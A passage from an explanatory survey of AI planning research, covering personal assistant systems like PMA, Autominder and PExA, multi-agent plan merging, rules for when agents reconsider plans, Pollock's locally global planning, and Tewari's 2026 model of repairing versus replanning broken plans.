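The suggestion about the operating room therefore describes something PMA couldn't yet do. PMA could put the patient's reminder in the calendar, since that only required working back from the date of the test, but it couldn't follow the user's progress and prompt her as deadlines approached. Elsewhere in the report, Pollack called PMA's monitoring mechanism inflexible, so PMA may have had a rudimentary form of monitoring. The group had not yet extended rationale-based monitoring to plans with exact times and branches.

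PMA compared a plan's cost in context with a threshold and notified the user of the result. (Pollack wrote that it notified the user when the cost "fails to exceed" the threshold, which may be a slip, or may mean that PMA pointed out plans whose cost was low enough.) The threshold takes the place of the known benefit in Horty and Pollack's theory. PMA could calculate how much a plan would add to the user's costs, but the user had to judge the plan's benefit.

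PMA also left the final decision to the user. The version the group described in 1999 made suggestions but did not act on them, and the group was still considering what would have to change if PMA had more autonomy. Leaving the decision to the user made PMA's mistakes less dangerous, because a user who knew that an estimate was wrong could ignore it. Pollack's final report describes no trial with users, and she wrote that the software was not ready to become a product. PMA therefore shows that a program can combine these forms of reasoning, but it provides no evidence that people manage their plans better with its help.

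### Later assistants

Pollack's group reused PMA's central algorithms in a project to help elderly people with cognitive decline manage their daily activities, replacing the academic procedures with ones suited to the new users. This work led to Autominder, a system for people with memory impairment, who need the reminders that PMA lacked.

By 2004, Pollack and her colleagues had methods for deciding what to remind someone about and when. Their program started with a simple schedule that issued a reminder for every activity at the earliest time. Because this could give the person many prompts for things she was about to do anyway, the program then searched for improvements. It took account of how important each activity was, how likely she was to forget it, her preferences and what she had already done. It was also designed to avoid repeatedly changing the reminders when her plans changed.

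To do this, the program had to infer what she had done from what it could observe. The group combined a model of how the program's beliefs should change over time with another that handled the timing of events. Pollack wrote that the combination generally performed well in their prototype, but she and her colleagues had trouble proving it correct and were looking at alternatives.

Pollack also helped develop PExA, the Project Execution Assistant, which was meant to help office workers who had too much to do. The 2006 version could carry out tasks the user handed over, asking her for information and for approval of important decisions. It could change her calendar and send emails, for example, though its developers still simulated purchases and conference registrations.

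PExA also checked new tasks against existing commitments. If the user asked it to register her for a conference and she didn't have enough money left for travel, it could suggest applying for a grant or postponing a planned equipment purchase. To check whether the user had enough resources for a task, PExA calculated bounds on what the different ways of carrying it out would require. This resembles using cost ranges to evaluate an option before a plan is complete, but PExA didn't use its bounds to judge whether a task was worth its added cost.

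### Merging plans between agents

An agent's costs can depend on other agents' plans as well as its own. In Cox and Durfee's example, one agent has to clean a kitchen and another has to clean all the floors in the house. If the floor cleaner sweeps the kitchen, the kitchen cleaner can mop without sweeping first. But if the floor cleaner takes their shared broom to another room, the kitchen cleaner has to wait.

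Cox and Durfee wrote a program that looks for work one agent can drop because another will do it. Each agent sends the program a hierarchy of plans, with general tasks at the top and basic actions at the bottom. The program starts at the top and works down, comparing the effects that each task is certain to have. When one agent's task covers all the certain effects of another's, the program can remove the second agent's task and make that agent wait for the first to finish. The program did not yet apply Yang's condition on preconditions.

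Starting with general tasks can reveal savings that a comparison of basic actions would miss. Suppose one agent's first step is to move the chairs and the dog, and its second is to sweep and shut the cupboards. Another agent's first step is to move the chairs and shut the cupboards, and its second is to sweep and move the dog. No step in one plan has the same effects as a step in the other, but each agent's two steps together do the same job, so one agent can do it for both. Merging at this level also lets the agents leave some details open, such as whether to use a mop or a sponge.

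Cox and Durfee tested the program's speed on artificial plan hierarchies with five levels and two branches at each division. They compared it with a program that processed only basic actions, averaging thirty runs for each data point. As the number of possible merges increased, their program's time to find the optimal solution stayed roughly constant, while the other program's time grew linearly. They acknowledged that the advantage was smaller than it might have been, because general tasks have more effects to compare. Their very thorough search also slowed the program considerably. They had assumed that the agents had already resolved any conflicts.

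A merge that reduces the agents' total effort isn't necessarily good for each agent. The floor cleaner may do most of the work, and Cox and Durfee suggested that self-interested agents might need some form of compensation. The kitchen cleaner saves effort but now depends on another agent, and may wait longer for a clean floor than if it had swept the floor itself. Finding a merge can also take more effort than the merge saves. Cox and Durfee eventually aimed to give agents a way to determine when merging is worthwhile and how detailed the plans they compare should be.

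## When should an agent reopen its plans instead of holding them fixed?

Cost in context measures what an option adds to the plans an agent already has, so a poor plan can lead the agent to reject a good option. Suppose an agent has planned a weekend trip that is worth 200 to her and costs 120, for a net gain of 80. A client then offers her a job on the same weekend that pays 300 and would cost her 10, for a net gain of 290. She can't do both. If she holds the trip fixed, the compatibility filter rejects the job, and she misses the extra 210 she would have gained by switching. Even if she has already spent 50 of the 120 and can't get it back, the trip is worth only 130 to her from now on, still far less than 290.

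The usual reply is that the filter override can reopen the plan and let her compare the job with the trip. This works if the job triggers the override, but the override covers only options that conflict with her plans. Suppose she could do both by flying home for the day, which would bring the job's cost in context to 340. The job would then pass the filter, but she would decline it because that cost exceeds its value of 300, even though she would be better off cancelling the trip and taking the job. To handle this case, a designer would also have to let the agent reopen her plans when a valuable option is expensive only because of them.

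### What should trigger an override

The trigger has to take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. Cariani points out that the trigger must therefore be an imperfect predictor of what deliberation would conclude. If it restored only the options the agent would choose, she would have no need to deliberate.

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette tried a simple trigger in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes appear as the agent works. Their agent reconsidered when

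$$\text{points for the new hole} - \text{points for the current hole} > v$$

where the designer chooses the threshold $v$. With a threshold of 100, the same rule would make the traveller reconsider her trip, since the job is worth 210 more. But a Tileworld agent can see what every hole is worth, whereas the traveller has to work out the figures of 290 and 80, and by then she has done most of her deliberating. Cariani makes this objection to any trigger that compares the overall desirability of two options.

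Points can also be the wrong thing to compare. Suppose an agent needs five more points to reach a target and is heading for a ten-point hole twelve steps away. If a six-point hole opens two steps away, the agent could reach the target much sooner by changing course, but an agent following the rule would ignore the new hole because it is worth fewer points.

Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider its plans when an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. For the traveller, this could be the fee, which she can read in the client's message. If the job is dreadful, she has wasted only a little thought, because reconsidering doesn't commit her to anything. She is more likely to go wrong with an option that has many small advantages and no obvious large one, since nothing would prompt her to add them up.

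### Reconsidering often or rarely

An agent could instead reconsider on a schedule. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in simulations using a variant of Tileworld. As Cariani describes it, they compared a "cautious" agent that reconsidered at every clock tick, a "bold" agent that reconsidered only after completing its current intention, and a third agent that reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks.

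Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. For example, suppose a hole is ten steps away and each deliberation takes as long as one step. A bold agent that deliberates once gets there in 11 units of time, while a cautious agent that deliberates before every step needs 20. If nothing changes on the way, the extra 9 units are wasted. But if a much better hole opens after three steps, only the cautious agent will turn towards it.

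These early experiments established that no single rate of reconsideration suits every environment, but they did not identify a good rate for agents outside Tileworld. Cariani thinks a schedule is too crude, because whether an agent reconsiders should depend on what has changed and not just on how much time has passed.

Later work by Martijn Schut and colleagues partly accounted for this. In one of their models, the agent divides its average distance from all locations on the grid by the estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated. It reconsiders if the result is no greater than its distance from the hole it is heading for. If that hole is 4 steps away and the average distance is 6, one new hole gives 6 and the agent carries on, while three new holes give 2 and it reconsiders. Cariani objects that the calculation leaves out what the holes are worth.

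### John Pollock's case against optimal plans

An agent can also avoid protecting a bad plan by evaluating changes to its whole set of plans, including changes that drop some of them. John Pollock proposed this in *Locally Global Planning* (2000) and argued for it at greater length in *Against Optimality*.

He first argued that an agent can't always choose actions one at a time. Suppose it has to deliver a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. To put numbers on his example, let delivering each metal be worth 100, each trip cost 10, and the expected damage from overloading the truck be 40. Taking both metals in one trip is worth $200 - 10 - 40 = 150$, while taking only one is worth 90. An agent that compares only single trips would overload the truck, even though making two trips would be worth 180.

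This suggests comparing plans instead of actions, but John Pollock argued that an agent can't just look for the plan with the highest expected value. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to the first is worth 10, and delivering it to the second is worth 8. The robot could also recharge its battery, which is worth 5. Delivering to the second office and recharging is worth 13, which is more than delivering to the first office alone, but delivering to the first office and recharging is worth 15. The robot can nearly always improve a plan by adding another errand, so if it could adopt only a plan that no other plan beats, it would never adopt one.

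The robot could avoid this by comparing plans for the rest of its existence, since there would be no errands left to add. But even if only 300 yes-or-no facts mattered, such a plan would have to cover $2^{300}$ situations, or about $10^{90}$. John Pollock also argued that an agent in the real world may never finish reasoning about what its plans would lead to. It has to act on the best plans it has found, without knowing whether they are the best possible.

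His alternative is "locally global planning". The agent makes small plans for particular goals and merges them into a master plan, which contains everything it has decided to do but not yet done. It evaluates a change $C$ to the master plan $M$ by the difference the change makes to expected value:

$$MEV(C, M) = EV(M \Delta C) - EV(M)$$

Here $M \Delta C$ is the master plan after the change. The agent should make the change if the difference is positive. A change can delete plans as well as add them, so the traveller can consider replacing her trip with the job. That change is worth $290 - 80 = 210$, so she should make it.

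Evaluating a whole master plan could be a huge task. John Pollock thought that an advanced agent might have 1,000 plans of ten steps each, making a master plan of 10,000 steps. He therefore proposed that the agent assume its plans don't affect one another unless it finds a reason to think they do. It could then evaluate most new plans on their own, while watching for interactions.

### Does the argument count against Horty and Martha Pollack?

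John Pollock's criticism was aimed at work on planning with probabilities and utilities, including a 1998 paper by Nilufer Onder, Martha Pollack and Horty. It was not a reply to their theory of options, and his measure is close to theirs. If outcomes are certain, an option has a fixed benefit $b$, and the agent always finds the cheapest way to carry out its plans, then the value of adding the option is

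$$EV(M + o) - EV(M) = b - c(o \mid B)$$

which is the option's benefit minus its cost in context. The main difference is that he also lets the agent consider dropping plans.

His argument that optimal plans can't be defined doesn't apply to the minimum costs in Horty and Martha Pollack's theory. The robot could always find a better plan because it was free to add goals. In Horty and Pollack's calculation, the agent's tasks are fixed and only the way of doing them varies, so adding an unrelated errand can't lower their cost. The argument would apply to a broader calculation that gave each complete plan a value, unless the designer limited the goals those plans could include.

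The practical part of his argument does apply, because finding the cheapest plan can take too long, and an agent that settles for a more expensive one can get the cost in context wrong. Suppose the traveller going to the airport hasn't thought of the van, which costs 20, and believes that the taxi, which costs 45, is her only choice. A lunchtime meeting at her office then seems to add only 5, so she accepts it for its benefit of 15. It actually adds 30, because it stops her from taking the van. Under John Pollock's rule, she can correct this later. If she discovers the van in time, she can cancel the meeting and take the van, giving up the benefit of 15 to save 30. Horty and Martha Pollack's agent could use bounds to avoid some of these mistakes, but only if the lower bound on the background cost allowed for cheaper transport that she hadn't yet found.

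Piecemeal improvement can miss better plans. If the agent with the truck has decided to take both metals at once, replacing that plan with a trip for the gold alone reduces the value from 150 to 90. The agent finds the improvement only if it considers adding both separate trips together. John Pollock recognised this and acknowledged that a complete theory would have to explain how an agent selects which changes to consider. His rule determines whether a proposed change is worth making, but the agent still needs something like an override to prompt it to look for one.

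### Repairing, replanning or abandoning a broken plan

An agent may also have to reopen a plan because the plan no longer works, as when an airline cancels a flight. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari 2026) models this choice mathematically. Tewari correctly notes that Horty and Pollack don't address broken plans, since their agent is deciding whether to add something to plans that still work. He works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the paper's themes.

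In the model, an agent can repair the plan, make a new one or abandon the goal. Repairing the plan is worth

$$U_R(d) = V - c_R(d) - \Delta(d) - \sigma n\,\delta_R(d)$$

to the agent, while making a new plan is worth

$$U_P = V - c_P - \sigma n\,\delta_P$$

and abandoning the goal is worth a fixed amount, $W$. Here $V$ is the value of the best plan still available. The depth of the damage, $d$, is the share of the $n$ remaining steps that are broken or depend on a broken step. A repaired plan is worse than the best new one by $\Delta(d)$. The costs of making the repair and the new plan are $c_R(d)$ and $c_P$.

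The last term is a penalty for changing the plan, since people may have approved it and other agents may be relying on it. Tewari sets the penalty at $\sigma$ per unit of change. A repair makes $\delta_R(d)$ units of change per step, and a new plan makes $\delta_P$.

Here are the payoffs when half the plan is damaged, calculated from figures behind one of Tewari's charts. The plan has 30 steps, the best plan is worth 40 and replanning costs 3:

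| | No price on change | Price of 0.25 per unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair | 34.6 | 33.6 |
| Replan | 37 | 31 |
| Abandon | 30 | 30 |
| Best choice | Replan | Repair |

If changes to the plan carry no penalty, replanning gives a better result than repairing the existing plan. But replanning changes the plan by 24 units and repair changes it by fewer than 4, so repair is the better choice when the penalty is above about 0.12 per unit.

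Tewari proves that, under his assumptions, an agent should repair damage to its plan up to some threshold, and replan or abandon the plan beyond it. In one example, the threshold between repairing and replanning rises from a damage depth of about 0.32 with no penalty for changing the plan to about 0.65 with a penalty of 0.25. If the penalty is high enough, repairing is better than replanning at every depth.

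The structure of a plan matters because a failure in one step affects the steps that depend on it. If ten steps form a single chain, each depending on the one before, a randomly chosen failure affects 5.5 steps on average, compared with 3 if they form two independent chains of five. The agent may have to inspect the plan to find out how far the damage extends, but Tewari shows that inspection is worthwhile only if the result could change the agent's decision. If the damage is nearly always extensive enough to call for a new plan, the agent should replan without inspecting.

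Tewari also considers a plan that suffers repeated disruptions. If every revision has a fixed cost, the agent should sometimes keep a plan it would not choose if starting afresh. Repairs can also accumulate until further patching costs more than rebuilding the plan.

### A test with travel plans

Tewari compares his model with a benchmark from *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They gave three programs travel itineraries in which a flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable. In 500 cases, one thing went wrong. For 125 of these, the correct response was to report that no solution existed. In another 200 cases, all solvable, two or three things went wrong at once.

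One program used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver to build a new itinerary from scratch. IPyHOPPER, which doesn't use a language model, repaired the affected part of the existing plan and widened the repair if necessary. These were the results, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model for full replanning:

| | Full replanning | IPyHOPPER |
| --- | --- | --- |
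| Success with one disruption | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Itinerary preserved | 65% | 93% |
| Success with several disruptions | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Itinerary preserved | 57% | 87% |

The preservation percentages cover only successful repairs, but the gap was almost the same when Yuan and colleagues compared only the cases that both programs solved. IPyHOPPER usually took about two seconds, although it reached its 300-second limit in 12 of the 200 cases with several disruptions.

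These results support Tewari's assumption that repair changes a plan much less than replanning does. They don't test his threshold, since he fitted none of the model's parameters to the data. The full replanner had no instruction to preserve the old itinerary, so the results don't show how much of it the replanner could have kept.

The third program fits Tewari's main model less well. It used a language model to edit the itinerary directly, and with Gemini it used about 23,500 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) per single disruption, compared with about 1,400 for full replanning. Tewari's main model assumes that the effort of repair falls to zero as the damage becomes very small, but this program needed many tokens even for a one-item edit. Tewari also discusses a variant in which repair effort barely changes with the amount of damage, which is closer to what Yuan and colleagues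 found.

The traveller's request never changes in the benchmark, so the programs only have to rescue plans, not evaluate new options. Tewari cites other recent work on language-model agents, including rules to stop them from switching back and forth between plans and a 2026 benchmark on recovering when a tool fails. Yuan and colleagues mention two travel-planning systems, RETAIL and ATLAS, that handle complex or changing requirements. These systems come closer to Horty and Pollack's question, because a changed requirement can amount to a new goal, but Yuan and colleagues note that neither focuses on preserving an itinerary the traveller has already accepted.

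### What cheap computation changes

Bratman and colleagues valued plans largely because they limit how much further reasoning an agent has to do. The less effort that reasoning takes, the weaker this case for holding plans fixed becomes. Tewari considers the extreme case, in which replanning takes no effort and changing plans carries no penalty. His agent then makes a new plan after every disturbance, however small, and the only remaining reason to keep a worse plan is that others depend on it. He credits William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati with an earlier, informal version of this argument.

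The result assumes that replanning is reliable as well as free. Suppose a free planner fails one time in ten, leaving the agent with an outcome worth 20 instead of 40. Tewari's formula for unreliable planners treats this as a replanning cost of 2. With the other figures from the earlier example and repairs that always succeed, the agent should still repair damage up to a depth of about 0.24, even if nobody else relies on its plan. Tewari also notes that the agent need not replan after minor damage if small repairs are free and leave the plan as good as a new one.

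Other agents' reliance on a plan is harder to measure than the model suggests. Tewari counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, point out that this method treats two plans as identical if they contain the same actions in a different order. They also describe two planetary rovers, one of which relies on the other to send its experimental results to base. The rover sending the results could change most of its route without causing trouble, but dropping that transmission would break its commitment. An agent that tracked its commitments could replan freely around them, whereas one that only counted changes might preserve the wrong parts of its plan.

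An agent with plenty of computing power still needs to evaluate options in context. Even if it reopened all its plans for every new option, it would have to compare the best it could do with the option to the best it could do without it. In the weekend example, this comparison leads the traveller to take the job. More computing power would also help her find the lowest-cost ways of carrying out her plans, which Horty and Pollack's calculation requires. But the costs depend on how her activities affect one another, and the office meeting will make her miss the van to the airport however quickly she can replan.
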